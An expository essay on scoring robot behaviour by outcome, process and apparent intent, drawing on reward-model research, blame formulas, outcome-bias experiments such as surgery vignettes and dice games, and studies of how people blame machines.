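# Judging robot behaviour by outcome, by process and by apparent intent

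## What can be scored in a robot's behaviour

Robot evaluation means judging how well a robot did what someone asked. Engineers used to write a separate test for each task, such as checking that the bowl rested on the plate and the gripper was open. That becomes impractical once one robot can attempt many tasks from written instructions, so researchers have turned to neural networks that score videos of the robot. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods of this kind and finds that their scores measure different things, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two attempts is better. People who score robots must also choose what to measure, and different measures can give conflicting results for the same run.

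A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a robot. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, and a *rollout* is one execution of that policy, on a real robot or in simulation. The same policy can produce a different trajectory each time because, as Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position*, the world is partly random and an action does not fix its outcome. An *evaluator* is any person or model that scores a robot's behaviour. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluator a "verifier" and describes it as mapping a context (what the sensors recorded, the goal, perhaps an instruction) and a candidate to a score. The candidate may be a short burst of actions, a full trajectory or an entire policy. A *reward model* is a learned evaluator. The kind that Tian and colleagues study takes a sequence of observations and a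 written instruction and returns a number for every time step. Engineers often use these numbers to train the policy.

Suppose two robots each carry hot water past a child in a kitchen. Robot A takes a route with a 10% chance of a spill, and nothing spills. Robot B takes a route with a 1% chance, and the water spills. Robot A scores higher if we judge the outcome, but Robot B scores higher if we judge the risk of the route it chose.

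### Outcome, process and intent

An *outcome score* rates the end result. If robot A delivers the water and robot B does not, A scores higher. Most robot benchmarks report a success rate over many attempts, and in simulation the check can be as simple as a true-or-false test on the final state. Some learned evaluators give a finer grade. The models in *RoboReward* (2026) receive a task description and a video and return a number from 1 to 5 for how much progress the robot had made by the end.

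Outcome scores are popular because they take little effort to produce, people mostly agree on them, and the end result is usually what the robot's owner wanted. But they leave out how the robot achieved that result. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) notes that a direct, smooth success gets the same mark as one with repeated attempts and pauses. *RoboEval* (2025) compared two policies, Pi-0.5 and ACT, at packing a box, and their success rates overlapped (0.54 ± 0.14 and 0.48 ± 0.14). However, ACT moved with a quarter of Pi-0.5's jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and covered 1.7 metres, compared with 4.6 for Pi-0.5. Across all eight tasks in the benchmark, the policy with the highest success rate led on only a third of the other measures.

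A *process score* rates the quality of the robot's actions given what could be known when it took them. Robot B scores higher here because its route carried a tenth of the risk. An evaluator can't tell from a video of one run that a route carried a 10% risk, so they need some idea of what else might have happened.

In practice, evaluators often use a measure computed from the trajectory as a proxy for danger. One method that Wan and colleagues describe states a rule in a formal language and measures by how much the run satisfied or broke it. If the rule is that a cup must stay at least half a metre from a child, a robot that carries it past at 80 centimetres has a margin of +0.3 metres, and one that carries it past at 30 centimetres has a margin of −0.2 metres, whether or not anything spills. This margin reflects the danger if someone chose the right rule beforehand.

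Another substitute is efficiency. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates task progress at each moment on a scale from 0 to 1. Its process measure multiplies final progress by the ratio of net progress to total movement, forward and backward. A robot that advances steadily to the end scores almost 1. A robot that gets halfway, slips back to a quarter and then finishes scores about 0.67. Robot A would score almost 1, because its run was direct and the measure doesn't account for what the water might have done. Efficiency belongs in a process score, but a score based only on efficiency would miss everything wrong with A's choice of route.

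An *intent score* rates the goal that an observer attributes to the robot. Suppose robot A slowed down and turned towards the child as it came near. An observer might well conclude that A had noticed the child and was taking care, and might therefore rate A above B.

The observer may be right. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers a test. Roughly, an agent who performs an act intends an outcome if the agent would not have performed the act had it made no difference to that outcome. If A slows at every bend, and the route happens to bend towards the child, A would have slowed even if this had no effect on the child's safety, so it was not slowing to protect the child. The test requires knowledge of what the robot would have done in other circumstances, but an observer usually has only the motion. Motion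 on either a safe or a dangerous route can be *legible*, meaning that people infer a goal from it quickly and confidently.

### What the score is for

Which of these scores is the right one depends on what somebody will do with it. Four uses come up repeatedly.

The simplest use of a score is to choose between options, as when a laboratory picks the better of two policies or a robot picks the best of several candidate actions before moving. Liang and colleagues observe that choosing requires only the order of the candidates, so even a crude score can be good enough. Outcome scores work here if there are enough runs to average out luck, and the practical question is how many runs that takes. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a statistical procedure that checks results as they come in, and extends it to measures more detailed than success or failure. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for checking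 robots against written specifications, cites experiments in which partial-credit scores required fewer trials than binary ones.

A score needs to be more accurate when it is used for training. The training procedure adjusts the policy to raise the average score of its rollouts. Averaging reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct flaws in the score, because the policy moves towards whatever earns credit. If the reward model gives points for slowing down near a child, the policy will learn to slow down near children, as readily on the 10% route as on the 1% route. Liang and colleagues give the general rule that the fidelity a decision needs grows with the optimisation pressure it puts on the reward.

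A monitor that decides whether to stop a robot during a run has to forecast the outcome, because it does not exist yet. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor called Sentinel, which looks for erratic changes in the actions a policy proposes and uses a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, to check whether the task is advancing. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) add a prediction of where a proposed action will lead, so that a warning can come before the robot acts.

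A good monitor would have sounded an alarm when robot A set out, but because nothing spilled, anyone grading the monitor by outcomes would count a false alarm. The training data has the same problem. Liu and colleagues train their detector on successful and failed rollouts, and A's run would be included among the successes. To learn that the route is dangerous, the detector would need many runs along it, including some that end in a spill.

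The last use is assigning responsibility, and here Halpern's paper supplies a formula. Compare the act with each alternative that the agent had. The degree of blameworthiness for a harm is the amount by which the act made the harm likelier, judged before the act, with zero as the floor:

blame = max(0, P(harm given the act) − P(harm given the alternative)) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

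The agent's overall blameworthiness is the largest value that any alternative yields. The fraction at the end reduces blame when the better option would have cost more. The less the judge cares about cost, the larger N is. If the two routes cost the same and are the only options, robot A's blameworthiness for a spill is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, and robot B's is 0. If the safe route costs two units more and the judge sets N at 10, A's figure falls to 0.072. If either robot could instead have waited, at no cost and no risk, until the child left the room, A's figure rises to 0.10 and B's to 0.01. These figures are the same whether or not water reached the floor.

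Strictly, the formula rates the choice with respect to a harm, which never occurred in A's case. It is a process score that somewhat resembles a legal judgement. It also leaves open the large question of whose probabilities to use. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) notes that the definition takes a state of belief as input without specifying whose it is. Halpern's example is a doctor who honestly believes a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warning. The sensible standard there is what the doctor would have believed had he read it. By the same reasoning, a robot that puts the risk of its route at 1% because it never pointed a camera at the floor should not be judged by that estimate.

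An agent can cause harm without being to blame for it. *Responsibility and blame* describes a shooter who is certain, wrongly, that he does not have the live bullet. His degree of responsibility for the death can be 1 while his degree of blame is 0. Robot B is close to that position because its run caused the spill, but it had little reason to expect one.

### When a spill is evidence of carelessness

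All of this takes the two spill risks as known. Usually they aren't, and then the outcome does carry information about the process.

Suppose that an evaluator sees only whether the water spilled. The robot is either careful, with a 1% chance of a spill, or careless, with a 10% chance, and before the run the evaluator thinks the two equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities:

P(careless, given a spill) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

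P(careless, given no spill) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

Even careless robots deliver the water safely nine times in ten, so an evaluator who learns only that A succeeded has hardly any reason to think A is careful. A spill is strong evidence of carelessness, so an evaluator who learns only that B failed has good reason to think B is careless, but in this case would be mistaken.

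The calculation depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one robot in a hundred is careless, a spill raises the probability of carelessness from 1% to about 9%, so the robot that spilled is still very probably careful. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, accused two critics of research on such judgements of relying on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "careless robots spill" and "this robot spilled" to "this robot is careless". This reasoning is invalid as deduction, but a spill can justify a shift in probability, though only if the person judging has a defensible prior and the spill rates for both careful and careless robots. People who judge a single accident often have neither.

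Once the evaluator knows which route the robot took and what the risk was, the spill adds no information about the choice. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, explain why by sorting information according to who has it. Actor Information is what only the decision-maker knew at the time, Judge Information is what only the judge knows afterwards, including the outcome, and Joint Information is what both know. An outcome can help the judge guess at Actor Information, as in the calculation above, but not when the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew. An evaluator who still marks robot B down for its choice of route shows *outcome bias*, which is related to the problem philosophers call moral luck.

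Baron and Hershey also accept using outcomes to learn about the odds for next time. Someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns something about how many are red, but would learn nothing by drawing from an ordinary deck and putting each card back. If the 1% figure for B's route was only an estimate, the spill is a reason to raise it before the next delivery, but it does not change the information B had when it set out.

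### Partial views

Evaluators rarely see everything. They may miss a stretch of time, part of the scene, or the other runs that the same policy would have produced.

A *segment* is a part of one trajectory, and a *prefix* is a segment that starts at the beginning. Monitors always work from a prefix because the rest of the trajectory has not happened yet. Human raters often see a short clip. A clip of robot A slowing beside the child looks like care, but it omits the choice of route and the arrival.

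The camera view also limits the evaluator, who may have a recording of the whole run and still not see what matters. A camera behind robot B might show the arm and the cup but hide the puddle. Liang and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of robots at work by whether each view showed enough to judge the task, and over a third of the single views gave partial or insufficient evidence.

A longer clip can repair a gap in time, and a second camera can show the floor. Neither helps when the evaluator has one episode out of the many that a policy could produce. Perfect footage of robot A's delivery, from every angle, contains no spill and no sign of how often there would have been one. If A and B each make one delivery, and the two spills are independent, the outcomes fall out like this:

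| What happens | Probability | Outcome score prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither spills | 89.1% | neither |
| Only A spills | 9.9% | B |
| Only B spills | 0.9% | A |
| Both spill | 0.1% | neither |

If each robot makes only one delivery, the outcome scores usually don't separate them. When the scores do differ, the robot on the safer route scores higher eleven times out of twelve. A and B are an example of the less common case, in which the robot on the riskier route scores higher. More episodes help, but clean runs add evidence slowly. One spill multiplies the odds that a robot is careless by ten, while one clean run divides them by only 1.1, so it takes about 24 clean runs in a row to offset one spill.

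## How luck changes human judgement in a surgery vignette and a dice game

To measure outcome bias, psychologists tell people everything the decision-maker knew, vary only the result, and ask them to rate the decision. If the ratings differ with the result, luck has affected them.

### The surgery vignette

Baron and Hershey asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to judge a physician's decision. The patient is a 55-year-old man who has stopped working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from it. The physician goes ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), where 0 meant that operating and not operating were equally good. Baron and Hershey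 told them to rate the thinking behind the decision. Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Each student read both versions, spaced out among 13 other cases. Many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the study may understate the gap between ratings of successes and failures. The researchers asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had rated successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, yet all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

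Perhaps the students thought that a death showed clumsy surgery. In a later experiment the physician only made the decision and hospital staff operated, and a small bias remained. This explanation is even less plausible for gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one of them, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Luck affected their view of the safe choice too. They gave the decision to take the $200 a rating of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Raters who see a simulation of what a robot could have done instead might show the same effect, because the result of a single simulated run also depends partly on luck.

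*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online, compared with only twenty students in the earlier study. Each person read only one version and had to state the 8% death rate correctly before giving a rating. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

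Unlike the students, most of these people thought that results should count. Only 44 said that results definitely or probably should not count, and even they rated successes higher than failures (1.71 compared with 0.96). The question came after the rating, so some people may have been defending the ratings they had just given. Still, not everyone considers outcome bias a mistake on reflection.

The largest sample comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions, including the surgery case, to test whether language models could imitate individual people. The average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. When the same people answered the same version again about a month later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

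However, the two versions differed in more than the result. The successful operation had an 8% death rate and the fatal one had a 2% death rate, so the physician whose patient died had taken the smaller risk. Digital Twin Simulation's *Block* pages, which reproduce the questionnaire, show another difference in the repeat survey. The fatal version promised to raise life expectancy to 75, while the successful version promised 70. (The paper's appendix gives 70 for both.)

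Without surgery the man can expect 10 more years. If we count death in surgery as zero further years, the two operations offer on average:

successful version: 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years

fatal version: 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 years

With the appendix's figure, the fatal version offers 14.7 years. Either way it was the better decision, and it got the lower rating.

| Study | Death rate in the successful version | Death rate in the fatal version | Rating after success | Rating after death |
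|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 8% | 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 8% | 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first survey | 8% | 2% | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| Toubia and colleagues, repeat survey | 8% | 2% | 1.64 | 1.04 |

The mismatch makes the survey a poor measure of the size of outcome bias. The fatal operation had better odds, which should have raised its rating, so the gap of 0.78 is probably an underestimate. Each person also saw only one version, so nobody compared the two decisions and preferred the worse one.

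Toubia and colleagues gave the same vignette to their "digital twins", language models that had each received one participant's answers to other questions. The twins rated both operations favourably, with no significant difference between them. They seemed to show no outcome bias, but they also didn't rate the 2% operation higher, as a judge who considered the odds should have.

### The dice game

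A questionnaire rating has no consequences for the physician, but in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), people could take real money from a player who had bad luck. The player divides $10 between herself and a partner by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. Die A gives her all the money on a 1, 2, 3 or 4, splits it evenly on a 5, and gives it all to her partner on a 6. Die B usually splits the money evenly, and die C usually gives it all to the partner. Her choice of die shows what she wanted, but any die can produce any of the three results.

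The partner could then add up to $9 to her payoff or take up to $9 away, at no cost to himself. Partners wrote down a response to each of the nine combinations of die and result before they learned which one had occurred. The experimenters carried out the response in only one game in ten, and both players knew this. A player who chose the fair die was therefore unlikely to be doing so just to avoid a penalty. Thirty pairs played this game, and another 60 pairs played two comparison versions.

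Partners' responses were $4.29 lower on average after a selfish result than after an even split, but only $1.47 lower when the player had chosen the selfish die rather than the fair one. On these figures, partners treated a player more harshly, by $2.82, if she chose the fair die and rolled a selfish result than if she chose the selfish die and rolled an even split.

Of the 30 partners, 11 responded only to the result, 14 responded to both the result and the choice, and none responded only to the choice. The other five added $9 every time. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because 28 of the 30 mentioned a die's most probable result when they explained which die they expected the player to roll.

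Some of the $4.29 had nothing to do with blame. In one comparison version, the player had to roll a single die that made all three results equally likely, so she had no control over the result. Partners still gave her $2.17 less after a selfish result than after an even one, apparently to even out the money. The remaining $2.12 appeared only when she had some control. Someone scoring a robot has no money to even out, so the $2.12 is the better guide, and it is still more than the $1.47 for the choice.

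### Blame, wrongness and the choice of a partner

Luck affects some moral judgements more than others. In experiments that Cushman published in 2008, people called an action wrong mainly to the extent that the agent wanted and expected harm, whether or not any harm followed (Kupfer et al., 2026, *Mental states*). Judgements of blame and punishment in this work depended more on the outcome, according to Martin and Cushman (2015, *To Punish or to Leave*).

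Nautilus describes an example from Cushman's later work. A teenager drove through a pile of leaves and killed two children hiding in it. In an online survey about the case, 94% of people said the driver deserved prison. When the story was changed so that no children were in the pile, 85% said there should be no punishment at all.

It therefore matters whether we ask raters if a robot did something wrong or how much it is to blame. But careful wording does not always remove the effect of luck, since the surgery question was only about the decision and the outcome of the operation still affected the answers.

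How people plan to use their judgement also matters. Martin and Cushman ran a simpler game with $4 and two dice. The selfish die gave the roller all the money two times in three and otherwise split it evenly, while the fair die had the opposite odds. One group of 31 responders could add to the roller's payoff or take from it, and another group of 31 could keep the roller for the next round or switch to someone new.

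| Response | Influenced by the choice of die | Influenced by the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or punish the roller | 14 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| Keep or replace the roller | 24 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

Martin and Cushman had predicted this, reasoning that a person's intentions predict their future behaviour better than their accidents do. Rewarding and punishing are like using a robot's score to train a policy, and keeping or replacing a partner is like using the score to select one.

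One of Baron and Hershey's experiments suggests that luck influences whom people choose to make decisions for them. They asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate make choices for them. The classmate draws a card from one of two decks, and a red card wins the student and the classmate $20 each. One deck is half red, and nobody knows the mix in the other.

In the two relevant conditions, the classmate starts with the mystery deck, then switches to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a losing black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few reds, and makes less sense after a winning red card. So the classmate who switched after losing made a better decision than the one who switched after winning. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12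 became less willing.

A likely reason for the difference is that it is easier to tell what a player wants from their choice of die than how well the classmate reasons from their choice of deck. The students seem to have judged the classmate by results instead. People who select a robot usually face the harder task, because they want to know how good its policy is.

### The dispute about moral luck

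In the Harvard Gazette's *What really matters* (2009), Cushman suggests that policymakers should ask whether it would be fairer to focus on intent. Philosophers have debated this as the problem of *moral luck*, where our moral view of people depends on things they did not control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel set it out in a pair of papers in 1976.

Nagel starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Suppose two drunk drivers swerve onto the pavement, and one of them hits a child who happens to be there. They made the same choices, so the principle makes them equally blameworthy, yet hardly anyone treats them equally. Nagel didn't think we could settle the matter by applying the principle, because people don't choose their temperament or the situations they face either, and excusing everything outside their control would leave very little to judge.

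Williams was more willing to accept luck as part of how we see our own actions. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels a regret that no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off.

One reply to Nagel is that luck never changes what anyone deserves, and that outcomes are only evidence of how someone acted. On this view, we put more blame on the driver who hit the child because the accident suggests that he was driving worse. This explains a good deal of ordinary blame, since we rarely know how closely a driver was watching the road. It doesn't justify the partners in the dice game, who judged by the outcome even though they knew which die the player had chosen. Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn a useful rule, that bad results point to bad decisions, and keep applying it when they already know the relevant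 facts.

Another defence is that punishing bad results teaches people to avoid them. Martin and Cushman argue that this is why punishment in particular responds to outcomes. Someone who causes harm by accident can still learn from a penalty to behave differently. This explanation could hold even if people punish only out of a desire for retribution, since evolution or experience may have shaped that desire because it tends to teach.

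Martin and Cushman admit that the urge to punish does not work as intended in their own game. A player who chose the fair die has nothing to learn, and a penalty might even make her less generous. Gibson (2026) argues more broadly that evolutionary accounts based on the control of partners neglect how much even the earliest judgements of responsibility depend on intention.

The $4 game lets us work out how well such a penalty would teach. Suppose that the partner always takes $2 after a selfish result. The average payoffs are then:

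selfish die: $3.33 before the penalty, minus 2/3 × $2 = $2.00

fair die: $2.67 before the penalty, minus 1/3 × $2 = $2.00

Punishing the result only just removes the temptation to choose the selfish die. A $2 penalty for choosing that die would make it $1.33 worse than the fair one, and a 67-cent penalty would be enough to remove the temptation. A partner who can see the choice can therefore discourage selfishness more effectively by punishing the choice than by punishing the result.

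Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* also treats moral judgement as a way of creating incentives, and concludes that we should judge people by the consequences they could reasonably have expected. Rewarding lottery winners for their luck doesn't encourage good calculation. But a judge often can't tell what someone could have expected, and then the result may be the best evidence available.

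### If the agent is a robot

If the agent is a robot and deserves neither punishment nor reward, some of these arguments are no longer persuasive. Whether people blame machines anyway is a separate question.

Marking down an unlucky robot does it no injustice, so the robot no longer needs the protection of Nagel's principle. But there is still a practical reason to discount luck, because a buyer wants to know how a policy will perform next time, and rejecting the better policy after one unlucky run is an expensive mistake. It may also be unfair to the engineers who built the policy. Unless the robot has a point of view, only the people who built or deployed it could feel the regret that Williams describes.

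The evidence argument still holds because it doesn't depend on what anyone deserves. An evaluator also has less need to rely on one result, since they can often run the same policy again, perhaps hundreds of times, which a court can't do with a driver.

The teaching argument is irrelevant when somebody is only selecting a robot, because a low score doesn't change a fixed policy. In training, though, the argument works better than it does for people. Sarin, Ho and colleagues find in *Punishment* that people treat punishment as communication, and expect a penalty that costs nothing but sends a message to work as well as a costly one. A person who chose the fair die and lost money might take the wrong message from the loss. A standard training procedure instead makes actions more or less likely according to the scores that follow them. Over thousands of rolls, choosing the selfish die would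 lead to a penalty for a selfish result twice as often as choosing the fair one. If each penalty were larger than $2, the policy would shift towards the fair die, even though a third of its fair choices led to a penalty.

Averaging also reduces the harm from biased raters. Suppose raters gave 1.81 to every successful operation and 0.45 to every fatal one, as in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, and ignored the odds. An operation with an 8% death rate would average 1.70, and one with a 2% death rate would average 1.78. The safer operation would average only 0.08 higher, while luck can change a single rating by 1.36. The gap would reach twice its standard error after about 100 ratings of each operation.

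Rare harms need far more data than that. If a robot's choice causes an injury once in 10,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 training runs will contain no injury at all. A penalty for injuries would then never be applied, so training would not discourage the choice unless someone scored the choice itself.

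## Whether people blame machines for harm or for intentions

Many philosophers think that blaming a robot makes no sense, because a robot can't feel guilt or grasp why it should not have caused harm. But *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) cites experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm. Studies conflict over what this blame depends on. One large set of experiments suggests that people judge machines mainly by the harm they do. In Stuart and Kneer's own experiment, though, people blamed a robot less when its decision poisoned the local water than when rain happened to prevent the damage.

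### Evidence that outcomes matter more for machines

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues gave short stories to 5,904 people in the United States. Each story had two versions, identical except that a person acted in one and a machine in the other, and 150 to 200 people read each version. The researchers made more than eighty of these comparisons. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was, and answered practical questions such as whether they would hire the agent for a similar job.

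In one version of a story, a supermarket's driver swerves on a windy day to avoid a falling tree, loses control and seriously injures a pedestrian. In the other, the vehicle is a driverless car. Readers considered the driverless car's accident clearly more harmful, although the pedestrian suffered the same injury. They liked the human driver more, rated the driver's action as morally better, and were more likely to say they would have done the same. If anything, they thought the driverless car's swerve was slightly more intentional than the driver's.

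Another set of stories varied luck directly. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and either a politician or an algorithm must choose between saving half of them for certain and trying to save everyone, with a 50% chance of success. When the attempt to save everyone failed, people rated the politician much more favourably than the algorithm, though they saw the two decisions as equally intentional. When the decision was to save half the town, the moral ratings hardly differed.

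However, people also preferred the politician when the gamble succeeded and everyone lived, so harm can't be the only reason they rated the algorithm lower. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people give a politician credit for trying to do the right thing, but see an algorithm that fails as defective.

People sometimes judge a human more harshly than a machine for the same act. Readers thought it more wrong for a human cleaner to wipe a bathroom floor with an old national flag than for a robot to do it. They also tended to judge humans more harshly than algorithms for biased hiring and promotion decisions.

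To explain the pattern, the researchers modelled how ratings of wrongness depend on ratings of harm and intention. Hidalgo gives the simplest version in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. For machines, wrongness rises almost entirely with harm. For humans, it rises with harm multiplied by intention:

machine: wrongness ≈ a + b × harm

human: wrongness ≈ c + d × harm × intention

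The letters stand for constants that the researchers estimate from the ratings. If a human driver did not mean to hurt anyone, intention is close to zero, so the product stays close to zero however bad the injury is. A driverless car's wrongness is not reduced in this way. If the act was deliberate, the human's wrongness rises steeply with the harm.

Hidalgo and colleagues also found that readers tended to attribute either a lot of intention or very little to a person, and something in between to a machine. Readers could therefore excuse a human driver completely for an accident while still attributing a little intention to a self-driving car.

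### How large the difference is

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, fitted a fuller version of the model to ratings from 625 people in the UK. Participants read nine stories, eight of them from the earlier project, about an agent called Alice, who was either a human or a machine. The researchers reproduced most of the earlier differences, but the effects were smaller. On a scale from 0 to 1, with H for perceived harm and I for perceived intention, they estimated:

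human: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

machine: wrongness = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

Both equations contain the same terms, so the difference is one of degree. For a severe accident, with harm at 0.8 and intention at 0.1, they predict a wrongness of 0.38 for a human and 0.50 for a machine. For a deliberate act with the same harm and intention at 0.9, they predict 0.82 and 0.77. The machine's act scores as more wrong than the human's in the accident and slightly less wrong in the deliberate case, as the simple model predicts. But the increase in intention still adds 0.27 to the machine's wrongness, so it is an exaggeration to say that people judge machines by outcomes alone.

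Harm and intention together account for about half of the variation in how wrong people judge human actions to be, but only 27% for machine actions. Much of the variation for machines must come from other factors or from differences between readers.

The model also provides little evidence about outcome luck. The same people rated both harm and wrongness, and someone who disapproves of an action may rate it as more harmful for that reason. Nearly all of the nine stories end badly, so a higher harm rating usually means a worse outcome, such as a devastated town instead of a disturbed grave. To isolate luck, researchers need to compare the same decision with a good ending and a bad one.

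### The inverse outcome effect

Stuart and Kneer made that comparison with a story about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In one version, the season is dry, the pollution is severe and many people fall ill. In the other, a near-miss, heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed.

Stuart and Kneer described Jarvis as an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". They also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and which of two outcomes followed, which made twelve versions. Each of 513 Americans read one version, about 43 people per version, and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

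Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered far more than any other factor. It accounted for 19% of the variation in wrongness ratings that the other factors left unexplained, and 22% for blame. The outcome accounted for 1.8% and 0.2% respectively. When Jarvis knew, average blame was above the midpoint of the scale for the employee, the company and the robot.

Surprisingly, readers blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the *inverse outcome effect*, because people usually blame a human more when harm follows, as readers did here when the employee had not known about the pollution. When people fell ill, readers also blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, whether or not the robot had known.

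There is strong evidence that the outcome affected blame differently for the robot than for the other two agents (p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). The evidence that harm reduced the robot's blame is weaker, with p = 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and p = 0.078 when it did not. These results come from separate groups of readers and point in the same direction, and combining them by a standard method gives a p-value of about 0.01. But Stuart and Kneer did not expect the effect, and all 181 people who rated the robot read about the same farm.

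Their preferred explanation is that when people have fallen ill, somebody ought to answer for it, and a robot can't do so in a satisfying way. Readers may therefore hold back some blame from the robot to keep looking for a responsible human, which they have less need to do after a near-miss. In an earlier version of the paper, Stuart and Kneer also suggested that people use blame to teach. On this account, people try to correct the robot after a near-miss, but after real harm they turn to the human whose behaviour they see as the true cause.

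Some results from Hidalgo and colleagues fit the idea that people look for somebody else to hold responsible. In three stories about advertisements that caused public outrage, participants placed more of the responsibility on the company if an AI system had designed the advertisement than if a human marketer had. But every version of these stories ended in outrage, so the results can't show whether people look for somebody else because the outcome is bad.

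Harm may make a robot seem to have less of a mind, but that doesn't explain why harm reduced blame only for the robot. Swiderska and Kuester, in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, found that people attributed less of a mind to malevolent robots than to benevolent ones, but that they did so to the same extent with cruel humans. The robot on the farm also wasn't malevolent.

Stuart and Kneer worry that if people blame a robot less after harm than after a near-miss, training it on their verbal feedback could make it more willing to risk human health. The danger depends on whether the people giving feedback know what the robot knew. In this experiment, people still blamed a robot that knowingly polluted the water much more than one that did so unknowingly, so feedback from people who can tell the difference would mostly discourage the risk.

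### Why the findings conflict

Part of the conflict comes from the difference between wrongness and blame. Hidalgo and colleagues modelled ratings of how wrong an action was, while the inverse outcome effect concerns how much blame the agent deserves. People can fully condemn an action and still divide the blame among a robot, its owner and its manufacturer. When Stuart and Kneer asked about wrongness, the robot's average rating was about the same as the employee's and the company's.

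However, the model predicts that a machine's state of mind should affect judgments of wrongness less than a person's does, but Stuart and Kneer found that knowledge affected those judgments about equally for all three agents.

The stories may explain this. The driver who swerves to avoid a tree had no time to weigh the danger, and readers can easily imagine doing the same. That sympathy helps the driver but not the driverless car. A farm manager who knowingly pollutes the groundwater has no obvious claim on anyone's sympathy, so he has less of an advantage over a robot in the same role.

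How the machine is described also matters. Stuart and Kneer described a robot that could make its own decisions and, in half the versions, knew what the fertiliser would do. Hidalgo and colleagues usually said only that the agent was an algorithm, a robot or a driverless car.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such descriptions change people's judgements. They described the machine version of Alice as high or low in *agency*, the capacity to plan and act, and as high or low in *experience*, the capacity to feel things such as pain or guilt. This produced four different machines. Experience had no consistent effect, but agency did. Their equations give the following predictions for the severe accident and the deliberate act above:

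| Agent | Wrongness of the accident | Wrongness of the deliberate act |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On these figures, people judge a machine much as they judge a human once they believe it can plan and act. However, Zhang and colleagues built the two machine equations only from terms that were statistically significant in both analyses. If we put the missing terms back, using their first analysis and a machine low in experience, the accident figures barely change (0.41 for high agency and 0.53 for low). The figures for the deliberate act become 0.74 for high agency and 0.75 for low, so the difference almost disappears. The evidence that agency makes people more lenient about accidents is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them harsher about deliberate harm.

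This could explain why readers took the farm robot's knowledge as seriously as the employee's, but not why they blamed it less after harm. If the robot's agency made people judge it like a human, they should have blamed it at least as much when harm occurred as when it didn't.

Other studies also have conflicting results about agency. Stuart and Kneer report that in a related experiment, described in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021), people put more blame on AI systems that they considered more cognitively sophisticated. That experiment also involved a risky fertiliser, so it need not contradict a finding that agency excuses accidents. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and an autonomous robot almost as much as a human. But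 it also cites a study in which people attributed more responsibility to partners who seemed to have less agency.

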